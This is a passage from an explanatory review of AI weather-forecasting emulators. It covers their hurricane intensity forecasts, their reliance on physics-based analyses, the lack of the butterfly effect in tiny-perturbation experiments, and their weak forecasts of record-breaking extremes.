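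Three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles were at least a day too late and too far west, towards Louisiana and Mississippi, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average. An error of a day matters a great deal to people deciding when to evacuate. But this was only one storm, and the physics-based models did unusually badly on it.

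Final scores for 2026 are not out yet. NHC published its 2025 report at the end of March, so a full comparison will probably come next spring. In mid-October, DeepMind's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Most of the evidence will come from the eastern Pacific, which had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026). The Atlantic had ten named storms, and only Isaias became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

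### Good tracks, weak storms

ECMWF's AIFS also forecast the 2025 tracks well, but its winds were almost 29 knots too low on average, enough to turn a Category 1 hurricane into a tropical storm. Lowry calls its intensity forecasts worse than a simple climatology.

Large air currents steer a cyclone, and these appear clearly on a coarse, smooth map. The cyclone's strongest winds blow in a ring around the centre that may be only a few grid points wide. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) points out that the reanalysis data smooth out such features before training starts. Training on squared error smooths them further. According to ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, this smoothing improves global scores and track forecasts but makes the extremes too weak. The network with the best score on the usual global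 measure can therefore forecast hurricane winds poorly.

DeepMind's model uses a grid of about 28 km, similar to that of the AIFS, but has this problem much less. The difference seems to come from the training data. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes training on global weather data together with records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The network learned to output a storm's maximum wind directly, so nobody has to read it off a smoothed wind map. A smaller version on a 111 km grid also does well. Google DeepMind calls it an open question how forecasts on such coarse grids can be so accurate.

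In August 2026 ECMWF published a method for correcting the AIFS's tropical cyclone intensity forecasts without changing the AIFS itself. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system that takes the AIFS forecast of a storm and its surroundings and predicts the error in the forecast intensity. The system combines decision trees, which use summary figures such as the storm's predicted track and strength, with a small network that processes maps centred on the storm. The team trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those from 2025.

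The average wind bias shrank from about −29 knots to −2, and the typical error fell by two thirds, to about 11 knots, which was statistically indistinguishable from the error of DeepMind's model. For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, the error dropped from about 70 knots to 23. Evidently the AIFS forecasts already contained much of the information needed to estimate a storm's strength, even though their wind maps did not show it.

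The correction is still a prototype, and ECMWF lists running it in real time as a next step. The first version works from AIFS Single, and the team has still to train it for the ensemble that professional forecasters prefer. Like the other systems, it underestimates the peak of some storms that strengthen very fast. (How emulators handle storms stronger than any in their training data is a separate and harder test.)

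### What the forecasts rest on

Emulators build on physics-based modelling more than they replace it. WeatherNext 3 trained on ERA5 from 1959 to 2015 and on ECMWF's operational analyses for later years. Computing times of a minute or a few minutes per forecast don't include the decades of physics-based modelling behind those data.

An emulator can outperform the physics-based model used to produce its training data because observations correct that data. At every cycle, they pull the analysis back towards the real atmosphere, so the training examples show roughly how the weather moved from one state to the next, including in cases the physics-based model would have forecast wrongly. Koehler and Thuerey found a less ordinary way for a network to outperform its solver, in which the network's bias happens to cancel the solver's.

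The starting states also come from physics-based models. ECMWF states that AIFS ENS v2 starts from the physics-based model's initial conditions and trains on no observations directly. WeatherNext 3 is a partial exception because it also takes in hourly satellite images, which are at least five hours more recent than the latest analysis, though it still needs two analysis states to begin. Rasp and colleagues found that updating the forecast every hour gained two to three hours of lead time for rain.

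This dependence became a problem when ECMWF changed its physics-based system on 12 May 2026. The new version, cycle 50r1, strengthened the links between ocean and atmosphere, represented snow on sea ice better and produced a more accurate analysis. Yet forecasts from the existing AIFS got markedly worse when they started from that analysis, a result ECMWF (2026) describes as unexpected. Clare and colleagues report that the error in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. The network had learned how the atmosphere evolves from the old system's analyses, including their systematic errors, so the more accurate starting states differed from those it was trained on.

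Chantry and colleagues tried two ways of using five months of ECMWF trial data from early versions of the new system. Fine-tuning on those months alone, as a last step, either overfitted or failed to learn the new analysis, depending on the learning rate. Mixing them with the older operational data worked better, and the retrained AIFS clearly outperformed the old one when both started from the new analysis. Its errors in Arctic temperature were still up to 30% higher than those of the old AIFS started from the old analysis. Chantry and colleagues expect more data, covering more of the year, to help.

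WeatherNext 3's training data include a little over five months from the new system. WeatherNext 2 had none, yet in July and August 2026 it was about level with AIFS ENS v2 on temperature at weather stations. So the damage varies, and a summer test would miss the Arctic winter, where the AIFS performed worst.

Soon after AIFS Single went live in February 2025, blobs of rain began to appear in its forecasts far from any real weather system. In its slides, ECMWF (2026) calls the fault "rain pox" and traces it partly to an upgrade of the physics-based model that changed the soil moisture in the starting states. A corrected version followed on 27 August 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Smaller declines in skill may be common. ECMWF's technical advisers noted a small loss of skill over twelve months in the AIFS and several other emulators,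 and Clare and colleagues find that training on more recent analyses improves the AIFS. Ageing training data is a plausible cause of the decline, though the advisers did not name one.

One difficulty with learning directly from observations is that weather stations are unevenly distributed. WeatherNext 3 learned station temperatures from about 5,000 airport stations, some 15,000 stations in regional networks, mostly in Europe and North America, and a small number of ships and buoys. At first its forecasts had strong biases where stations are rare, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. To fill the gaps, Rasp and colleagues added values at 2,000 random locations per hour, interpolated from ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses. This greatly reduced the biases without reducing accuracy at the held-out stations. Those stations belong to the same networks as the training stations,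 however, so the 40% improvement in temperature forecasts mostly applies to regions that are already well observed.

Rasp and colleagues also found that, during long forecasts, cloud cover at some grid points drifted to impossible values outside the range the network had trained on. They fixed this by clipping the values to between 0 and 1 at every step.

Several groups are building emulators that forecast directly from observations, without an analysis in between. Most of the global ones are not yet operational or have coarser grids than physics-based models. ECMWF is pursuing the idea partly so that upgrading one system no longer means retraining the other. Until then, ECMWF can keep its emulator working through an upgrade because it controls both systems and can produce months of sample data before the switch.

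## Tiny-perturbation experiments and the limit of predictability

Real forecasts start from an analysis that contains errors. Tiny-perturbation experiments estimate how far ahead a forecast could reach if the starting state were almost perfect. Physics-based simulations mostly give a limit of two to three weeks. Some emulators show no limit in the same experiments, and two researchers have used an emulator to argue that the atmosphere is predictable for more than 30 days.

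### Why the limit may be finite

In Lorenz's three-variable system, each thousandfold reduction in the starting error adds the same amount of forecast time, so there is no final limit on how far ahead it can be predicted. The atmosphere differs because it contains motions of many sizes. In 1969 Lorenz showed, with a simplified model of turbulence, that errors in small motions can spread to larger ones so fast that even the largest become unpredictable after about two weeks. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this process, not for ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

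The limit is finite because small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster. Suppose errors take five days to spread from motions 2,500 km across to motions 5,000 km across, and each halving of the size cuts that time to 63%. Starting from infinitely small errors, the whole journey takes

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Removing every error in motions larger than about 5 km would give a forecast of 13.4 days. Removing all the smaller errors as well would add about three hours.

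The five days are only illustrative. The 63% comes from turbulence theory and applies to the atmosphere only below about 400 km, where energy falls off less steeply with decreasing scale than it does at larger scales. The sum is finite because of those small scales.

The length of the predictability limit is less certain than its existence. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive mid-latitude storms. More recent simulations that include both give a limit of about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

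In 2007, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues described how small differences between two runs grow in three stages. First, a tiny difference changes which thunderstorm clouds grow, and within 6 to 12 hours the cloud fields of the two runs no longer match. Gravity waves and outflow from the storm tops then carry the differences outwards, and the larger-scale winds adjust to them. Finally, the differences grow with the ordinary high- and low-pressure systems until they reach planetary scale. Today's forecasts start with errors large enough to begin at the final stage.

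### Perturbations at 0.1% of normal

Selz and Craig tested whether emulators reproduce this sequence. They ran five forecasts from almost identical states of the atmosphere on 26 June 2021. To create the differences, they took the perturbations that ECMWF uses to represent uncertainty in its analysis and reduced them to 0.1% of their normal size. For comparison, they ran ICON, a German physics-based model, on grids of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 km. The 2.5 km version simulates large thunderstorms directly, while the coarser ones approximate them.

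The six AI models were Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM, Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's FourCastNet. All ran on GPUs, and the team repeated the FourCastNet, GraphCast and NeuralGCM runs on CPUs. Pangu-Weather gave the same result on both types of processor.

The spread was measured by the variance of the wind across the five runs at a height of roughly 9 km. In ICON at 2.5 km resolution, this variance grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, from a millionth of the normal starting variance to about a tenth of it. Because variance is a squared quantity, the wind differences grew about 300-fold, from a thousandth of their normal starting size to about a third. An ordinary forecast error, which doubles in about a day, would have grown by a factor of 1.4 in that time.

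The table compares ICON with the AI runs on all six characteristics of the butterfly effect. The runs without numerical noise are Pangu-Weather, Aurora, and the CPU versions of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM. The runs with noise are GenCast, GraphCast on both CPU and GPU, and the GPU versions of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM.

| Characteristic | ICON | AI runs without noise | AI runs with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
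| Growth in the first 12 hours | Up to about 100,000-fold | Slow, or a slight decrease | Faster, most of all in GraphCast |
| Where differences appear | Where it rains | Where they appear in ordinary ensembles | Scattered, with no link to rain |
| Correlation with the spread in ECMWF's ensemble | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Highly variable |
| Scale of the largest differences after 12 hours | The smallest the model resolves | Larger than at the start | Smaller than at the start in some runs |
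| Share of growth due to air flowing outwards or inwards | Above 50% | 30–40% | Variable, below 50% |
| Limit of predictability | 12–13 days | None | 15–17 days in GraphCast and NeuralGCM, unclear in the others |

For the last row, the team ran 45-day forecasts with ten perturbation sizes, from 100% down to 0.1% of normal, and recorded when the spread reached a quarter of its final level. They left out the 2.5 km version of ICON because it needed too much computing time. In the other versions, reducing the initial errors at first extended the useful forecast steadily, but the gains shrank once the errors fell below about 10% of normal. In the AI runs without noise, each tenfold reduction extended it by the same amount.

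The fast growth in the remaining AI runs probably comes from rounding. GPUs run these networks at reduced precision, and the rounding errors act as random perturbations larger than the ones under test. On CPUs, the fast growth disappeared completely in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's spread fell about fivefold. Even in GraphCast, the small-scale differences stopped growing at less than a tenth of the difference between two unrelated weather states. The rounding noise eventually disturbed the large scales, which explains the apparent limit of 15 to 17 days, but without the storms and outflow that carry errors to larger scales in ICON.

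Selz and Craig had already found in a 2023 pilot study that Pangu-Weather lacked the butterfly effect, and they suspected that its overly smooth output was one of the causes. Smoothness alone is an unlikely explanation, because in the larger study ICON on an 80 km grid was about as smooth as most of the emulators and still showed all six characteristics, at least qualitatively.

These results rest on only one starting date and five ensemble members. The date was chosen for its strong thunderstorms over North America, so growth may be slower on other days, though the global averages also include tropical oceans and the southern winter. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between ICON's 100,000-fold growth and almost none. The 12 to 13 day figure is much weaker evidence because it also depends on the chosen threshold.

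Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested more start dates in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, running 16-member ensembles once a month through 2020 and 2021, with controls for GPU precision. Tiny perturbations again did not grow quickly in the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather or in a similar network of the team's own.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, returned to 26 June 2021 with four models that generate their own ensembles: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS ENS and the stochastic NeuralGCM. In all four, the differences between ensemble members moved towards larger scales over time, as they should. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models miss the fast early growth at small scales, but their experiment can show this only for NeuralGCM. At scales of about 400 km, the other three began with as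 much spread as ECMWF's ensemble, whose spread was already at its maximum. NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of that spread and should have caught up quickly, but its spread did not grow.

### Why emulators lack the butterfly effect

Selz and Craig blame the training data. The error in an analysis is about a thousand times as large as the perturbations in their main test. Two nearly identical analyses can therefore come from noticeably different true states, so a network cannot learn from the record what a tiny difference does. Training on squared error pushes a network towards the average outcome, which hardly changes when the input changes slightly. This also applies to NeuralGCM, whose network learned from the same data to correct its physics solver towards the same target.

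Hassanzadeh and colleagues agree that the cause lies in the data, but they attribute it to missing detail rather than errors. They trained emulators on output from PlaSim, a simple climate model whose states are known exactly, and the emulators still lacked the butterfly effect. They then used a version of Lorenz-96 with 8 slow variables, which represent the large-scale flow, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all 264 variables at every solver step reproduced rapid error growth similar to the butterfly effect, even though they were trained on squared error. In networks trained only on the slow variables, at every tenth step, errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate, and forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times more accurate.

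This suggests that the emulators succeed partly because a network can learn the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without ever receiving the fast variables, and so avoids the rapid growth of errors in them.

Pangu-Weather fits this pattern less well. It has four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When the team ran each one continuously, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour step but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour step, and the 1-hour version's small-scale errors grew fast. But the 1-hour version applies an imperfect network 24 times a day, which alone could ruin a forecast. It also behaves unphysically near the poles, and its early error growth is not concentrated in areas of rain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it has the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz-96 result is stronger, because networks without the fast variables lacked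 the butterfly effect even at the solver's own time step.

The same team trained networks to run the weather backwards. A network trained on ERA5 predicted the past with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. Running the real atmosphere backwards should be practically impossible, because friction destroys information and reversing friction makes small errors grow very quickly. The atmosphere the network learned must therefore be much smoother and closer to reversible than the real one.

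### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used an emulator to challenge the two-week limit itself. They ran GraphCast from an ERA5 state, compared the forecast with what ERA5 later recorded, and calculated how each number in the starting state affected the error. They then changed the starting state slightly to reduce the error:

new start = old start − η × (gradient of the forecast error)

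Here η sets the size of the change. The procedure began with two-day forecasts and repeated the correction many times, lengthening the forecast three days at a time.

They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020, a year GraphCast had not trained on. When they optimized over 14 days, the squared error at day ten fell by 86% on average (a drop of about 63% in the typical size of the error) and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used higher-precision arithmetic and optimized over 32 days. Those forecasts had useful skill at predicting large-scale pressure patterns for 27.5 days, and some detectable skill for 33.

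Vonich and Hakim first argued that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales. They reasoned that if the limit were two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast of the real atmosphere beyond it. If they are right, errors in thunderstorms only weakly affect the large-scale flow, and emulators lose little by leaving out the rapid growth of those errors.

But a good starting state can exist even when nobody could have predicted the outcome. Take the doubling rule from the discussion of shadowing, and let a coin toss add or subtract 0.001 after each doubling, much as an unpredictable thunderstorm might nudge the large-scale flow. A forecaster who knows the starting number exactly, but not the tosses, loses the trajectory after about ten steps. Someone with a record of the tosses can follow it using the plain doubling rule. If kₙ is the nth nudge, adding

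k₁/2 + k₂/4 + k₃/8 + …

to the starting number keeps the run within 0.001 of the truth for as long as the record lasts.

GraphCast is far more complicated, but its starting state was also optimized using the weather it was meant to forecast. Almost all of the month over which its forecasts had skill falls inside the 32-day window used for fitting. The forecasts optimized over 14 days are more informative. After day 14, their errors grew at the same rate as those of ordinary forecasts, and their advantage had disappeared by about day 30. This is roughly what we would expect if predictability ended two weeks after the last observation that influenced the starting state.

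The corrections might also compensate for GraphCast's own flaws. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the optimized starting states to Pangu-Weather. Its squared error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day, and some forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting states that GraphCast uses and omits some variables. The pair's earlier study had found similar gains in both models, but it covered only one event, the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021.

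Some of the correction probably fixes real errors in ERA5. On average it strengthened the tropical circulation, which weather balloon data suggest is too weak in ERA5. A smaller test with another reanalysis, NASA's MERRA-2, gave equal or larger gains. But adding the average correction to every starting state cut the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

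There is also evidence that emulators remove errors that the real atmosphere might amplify. When Vonich and Hakim added small random noise to GraphCast's starting state, the resulting differences shrank at first and then doubled about once a day. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) added much larger noise to several emulators. Aurora removed most of it and returned to realistic weather, even when started from a picture of a cat. GraphCast handled noise of that size badly, so the damping has limits.

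A follow-up study weakens the case for a longer limit of predictability. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting states fixed and made small changes to GraphCast's weights, fitted separately to each of 36 dates in 2017. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting states. So a good fit to one stretch of weather is not enough to tell whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

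They then allowed a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This rule changed how much the optimized states reduced the error in large-scale pressure patterns, from 79% to 31% in GraphCast and from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. Much of the original correction was evidently specific to GraphCast, and even the rest could reflect biases that both models learned from ERA5. Vonich and Hakim are now uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer true limit, because they cannot tell where a meaningful fit ends and overfitting begins.

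The hindsight explanation is the better supported of the two, but this does not prove that the limit is two weeks. The two-week estimate also depends on models, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different start. Starting a physics-based model from the optimized states would be a useful next test.

### When the growth of tiny errors matters

Operational forecasts start with errors about a thousand times larger than Selz and Craig's smallest perturbations. Errors of this size grow mainly through highs and lows, and emulators reproduce this growth well. After the first 48 hours, the spread grew at a similar rate in every model Selz and Craig tested. An emulator can therefore get the best forecast scores and produce ensembles with a sensible spread without reproducing the butterfly effect.

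Some of the occasional forecasts that go badly wrong may be exceptions. Selz and Craig point to heavy thunderstorms over a continent and to tropical cyclones that turn into mid-latitude storms, where small errors may spread to larger scales fast enough to affect the forecast. They did not test emulators on such cases.

The missing growth matters more when scientists use an emulator to study the atmosphere. For example, a weather service might want to estimate how much forecasts would improve if better satellites kept reducing the starting error. An emulator without the butterfly effect would show the same number of extra days for each tenfold reduction, indefinitely. In ICON, the first tenfold reduction gives the full gain, and later ones give less and less. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also worry about long climate simulations and about ensemble forecasts several weeks ahead, which depend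 on differences growing at the right rate.

An emulator could learn the butterfly effect only from training data that contain it. Selz and Craig suggest training a generative model on many ICON ensembles started from tiny perturbations, but the model would work only for perturbations of that size and would be of little practical use in forecasting. One very long high-resolution simulation might also work in theory, though the length required is probably infeasible. In both cases the emulator would learn the behaviour of a physics-based model, not the atmosphere.

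## Record-breaking and withheld extreme events

To forecast a heatwave hotter than any in its training data, an emulator has to produce values that it never produced in training. In principle, a physics-based model does not have this limitation, because its equations also hold for very hot air, though its approximations for clouds and soil may get worse. Researchers have tested emulators on unfamiliar extremes in two ways. Some score forecasts of record-breaking weather after it happens. Others remove the strongest events from the training data, retrain the emulator and test it on events like those removed.

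Scher and Messori (2019) ran a small version of the second test on Lorenz's system. A network trained on the whole attractor reproduced it almost perfectly, but one trained with part of the attractor left out did very badly in that part. The same three equations govern every part, so that network had evidently not learned them. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in a review of 73 studies, only a handful of which deal with records.

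### Records set in 2018 and 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test on real records. It compares HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with the emulators GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. FuXi switches between three networks as the forecast gets longer.

A temperature in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record if it was higher or lower than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same land grid cell and calendar month. A wind speed counted if it was higher. For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell is counted separately at each time, so with two times a day, a three-day heatwave over 1,000 cells can add 6,000 records.

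Over all days in 2020, every emulator beat HRES on wind at nearly all lead times, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. But HRES beat every emulator on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and smaller after day five. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues plot temperature errors that grow over ten days to roughly 4 °C for all days and roughly 8 °C for heat records.

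The result held in 2018, across seasons and climate zones, and when the team kept only the largest exceedance per month in each grid cell. It also held for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's operational analysis and were scored against that analysis instead of ERA5.

The emulators forecast heat records as too cool, cold records as too warm and wind records as too weak, and the bias grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event beat the old record. A model that could never forecast beyond the old record would show this pattern. If the record were 41 °C, its forecast would be at least 1 °C too low on a day that reached 42 °C and at least 5 °C too low on a day that reached 46 °C. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. HRES also underestimated the largest heat and wind records, but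 by far less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

Scoring forecasts only on days chosen by their outcome can distort the scores, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. If tomorrow's temperature in a town is equally likely to be 38 or 42 °C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40. If the record is 41, that forecast is 2 °C too low on the days that break it, while a forecaster who predicts 42 every day has no error on those days.

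Zhang and colleagues checked for this by counting the records each model forecast, because a model that predicts extremes too freely would forecast too many. The emulators forecast too few, while HRES forecast about the right number, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. HRES also gave fewer false alarms than GraphCast when both correctly forecast the same share of records. The team then selected cases by forecast instead of by outcome, using those in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record, and HRES was again more accurate.

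Selection should affect both kinds of model. If HRES predicted 38 or 42 at random in the example, its forecasts on record days would also be 2 °C too low on average. So the emulators' much larger bias needs another explanation.

Zhang and colleagues think this is because the emulators cannot extrapolate, but their design can't isolate that cause, since HRES differs from the emulators in its resolution and starting data as well as its equations. The starting data favoured the emulators, because ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours after the start of the forecast, while HRES uses observations from only up to three hours after. The test also leaves out rain, because ERA5 represents it poorly in many regions.

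The main objection is that all the emulators in the study give a single forecast and were trained on squared error or something close to it, which rewards averaging. An ensemble trained on the CRPS can contain some members that exceed the record even when most do not. Zhang and colleagues expect such models to have the same problem because they learn from the same ERA5 data. In May 2026 their evaluation of probabilistic models was still under way, and Messori and colleagues found in November that independent tests of these models on records were largely lacking. Averaging probably doesn't fully explain the emulators' errors on records, at least for temperature. It should matter least in the first days of a forecast, when there is little uncertainty to average over, but HRES had its biggest lead in those days.

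### Removing the strongest cyclones

To find out whether missing examples cause the failure, researchers have to change only the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet. A "gray swan" here is an event that is physically possible but stronger and rarer than anything in the training data. The team trained the network 25 times, using five versions of ERA5 for 1979 to 2015 and five random sets of starting weights for each version.

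They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa. The test storms were the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, the team's threshold for Category 5.

| Training data | What the team left out | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
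| Random cut | 25% of states, none with a strong cyclone | About as good as with full data |
| No strong cyclones | The 25% of states with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (roughly Category 3 and above) | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | States with pressure below 988 hPa in that basin | In that basin, many storms fall well below 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | States with pressure below 988 hPa in that basin | In that basin, many storms fall well below 970 hPa |

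In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. When the networks had trained on the full data or the randomly cut data, almost all of the 255 forecasts took Lee's pressure below 970 hPa, about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken at first and then strengthen slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa over five days. Their forecasts would have led a forecaster to expect a Category 3 hurricane, but Lee reached Category 5.

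These networks did extrapolate a little, reaching about 8 hPa below their training limit of 988 hPa, but Category 5 required going at least 18 hPa below it. When forecasts began from a storm already stronger than the limit, the networks weakened it towards the range in their training data. A few runs did reach 970 hPa, but only because they had become unstable and were about to blow up.

This did not show up in the usual scores. All versions had similar accuracy on global weather, and the network trained without strong cyclones matched the full version on cyclone tracks and on Category 1 and 2 storms. The random cut rules out a general shortage of data as the cause. The team added noise to the inputs during training to keep the forecasts stable. Such noise can make a network respond too weakly to changes, but every version received the same noise.

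One popular remedy is to build physical laws into training. In a real cyclone, well above the ground, the inward force from the pressure difference almost balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. The broken balance therefore can't explain why only one version forecast Category 5 storms, and imposing the balance in training might not help.

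This experiment is much better evidence of cause than the record-breaking study, but it covers only one fairly old emulator and one kind of storm. Training each network took about a week on four GPUs, so Sun and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a larger model. The gap they created in the training data is also wider than the one a working emulator faces, because the full ERA5 record contains many strong cyclones. They tested no physics-based model on the same storms, so the study doesn't show that one would have done better.

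### Translocation and the Dubai floods

The networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one basin did much better. They forecast that test storms in that basin would strengthen, from both weak and strong starting states. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the network trained without strong storms in that basin did about as well as the one trained on the full data. It was less accurate on the rest, possibly because removing the western Pacific's strong-cyclone states, about half of the total, left fewer to learn from.

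Sun and colleagues use the term translocation for forecasting an event in one place by using what a model learned from events of similar or greater strength elsewhere. Extrapolation means forecasting an event stronger than any training example. In the cyclone experiment, the model partly succeeded at translocation but failed at extrapolation.

Translocation also seems to require the same kind of storm. The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many mid-latitude winter storms with equally low pressures, but these did not help. Winter storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water. The two kinds of storm have different winds at the same central pressure, so a network that learns how all the variables vary together can't copy the pressure from one to the other.

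In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real event, the storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth of rain (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). ERA5 smooths such peaks and shows 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square around the city. The highest value there between 1979 and 2021 was 33 mm.

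GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm of rain in Dubai five days ahead, with nearly the right timing. GraphCast forecast over 40 mm even eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and weather pattern right five days ahead but forecast only about 25 mm. ECMWF found that its physics-based model also forecast the event well, so the emulators did well on this event but did not outperform physics-based forecasting.

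Neither the southerly wind nor the humidity was unprecedented for Dubai on its own, but together they carried far more moisture north than in any earlier case there. ERA5 contains many storms of the same type elsewhere between 20° and 50° north, with similar moisture flows and as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues therefore attribute the good forecasts to translocation, meaning that the model learned from similar storms in other regions.

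The direct test would have been to retrain GraphCast or AIFS without those storms, but the team did not have the computing resources. Instead they fine-tuned on altered training data and measured which parts of the globe affect the next rainfall forecast for Dubai, and they interpreted both results as support for translocation. The Dubai measurement is the weaker evidence. GraphCast's forecast depended mostly on nearby conditions but slightly on the whole globe, and AIFS's depended on a wide band of latitude. As the team notes, this does not show that the networks learned from distant storms. The networks also would not need such a wide view to do so, because a network that applies the same learned functions at every location automatically carries what it learns in one place to others. The learned interpolation of Kochkov and colleagues did this when they doubled the size of the flow.

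To test whether GraphCast could extrapolate, the team chose the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with about 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Since it did this badly on very rare storms within the range of its training data, there is little reason to expect good forecasts beyond that range.

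Besides rarity, the smoothing of small-scale features can keep a forecast below the record, and this can look like a failure to extrapolate. FuXi's one-day forecast for Dubai reached 44 mm, well above the local record, but its five-day forecast stayed below that record. The event was equally rare in both cases, so most of the shortfall at five days comes from smoothing, which gets worse as FuXi's forecasts get longer.

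The Dubai result and the record-breaking study are somewhat hard to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues defined records by place and month, so a January heat record may be cooler than an ordinary July day in the same place. Many of their records must have had counterparts elsewhere in the training data, yet the emulators underestimated them. Perhaps translocation works only in part, as it did for most western Pacific cyclones. Heat also depends on local soil and terrain, whose effects may carry over less well than the structure of a storm. Sorting the records by whether the training data contained a similar event elsewhere would help to settle the question, but no one has done this yet. Even where translocation works, it depends on some region having already had such weather, and uniform warming may push the hottest regions beyond every example.

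### Single events and newer ensembles

Studies of individual events give mixed results, often within the same event. Messori and colleagues collect several that broke records:

| Event | Where emulators did better | Where physics-based models did better |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest heatwave, June 2021 | The sharp cooling after the peak | Total error over the region and period |
| Henan rainfall, China, July 2021 | Where and when the rain fell, several days ahead (GraphCast) | Amount of rain |
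| US cold front, December 2022 | Timing and position, three to four days ahead | Sharpness of the temperature drop |
| Northern China heatwave, June 2023 | Probabilities, from a generative ensemble | Neither kind got the full intensity in the northeast |

During the December 2022 front, the temperature at one point fell by 13.8 °C in ten seconds. The physics-based models moved the front too slowly. Schumacher and colleagues, who studied the front, suspect that the emulators got the timing right because they had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, the emulators did well on the front's speed, which was typical, unlike the rest of the event.

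A single event is weak evidence of how neural and physics-based models compare. For the winter storm that froze Texas in February 2021, Pasche and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather outperformed HRES at several lead times, while Huang and colleagues found that Aurora had fallen behind the American physics-based model GFS by day seven.

Among extremes that the training data do cover, emulators tend to be better at forecasting temperature, particularly in the tropics, and the position of large weather systems. Physics-based models tend to be better at forecasting the peak strength of storms. The two can also be combined. In one study of floods in northern China in July 2023, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 3 days ahead when the surrounding weather came from GFS, a global physics-based model, and 8.5 days ahead when it came from Pangu-Weather,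 an emulator.

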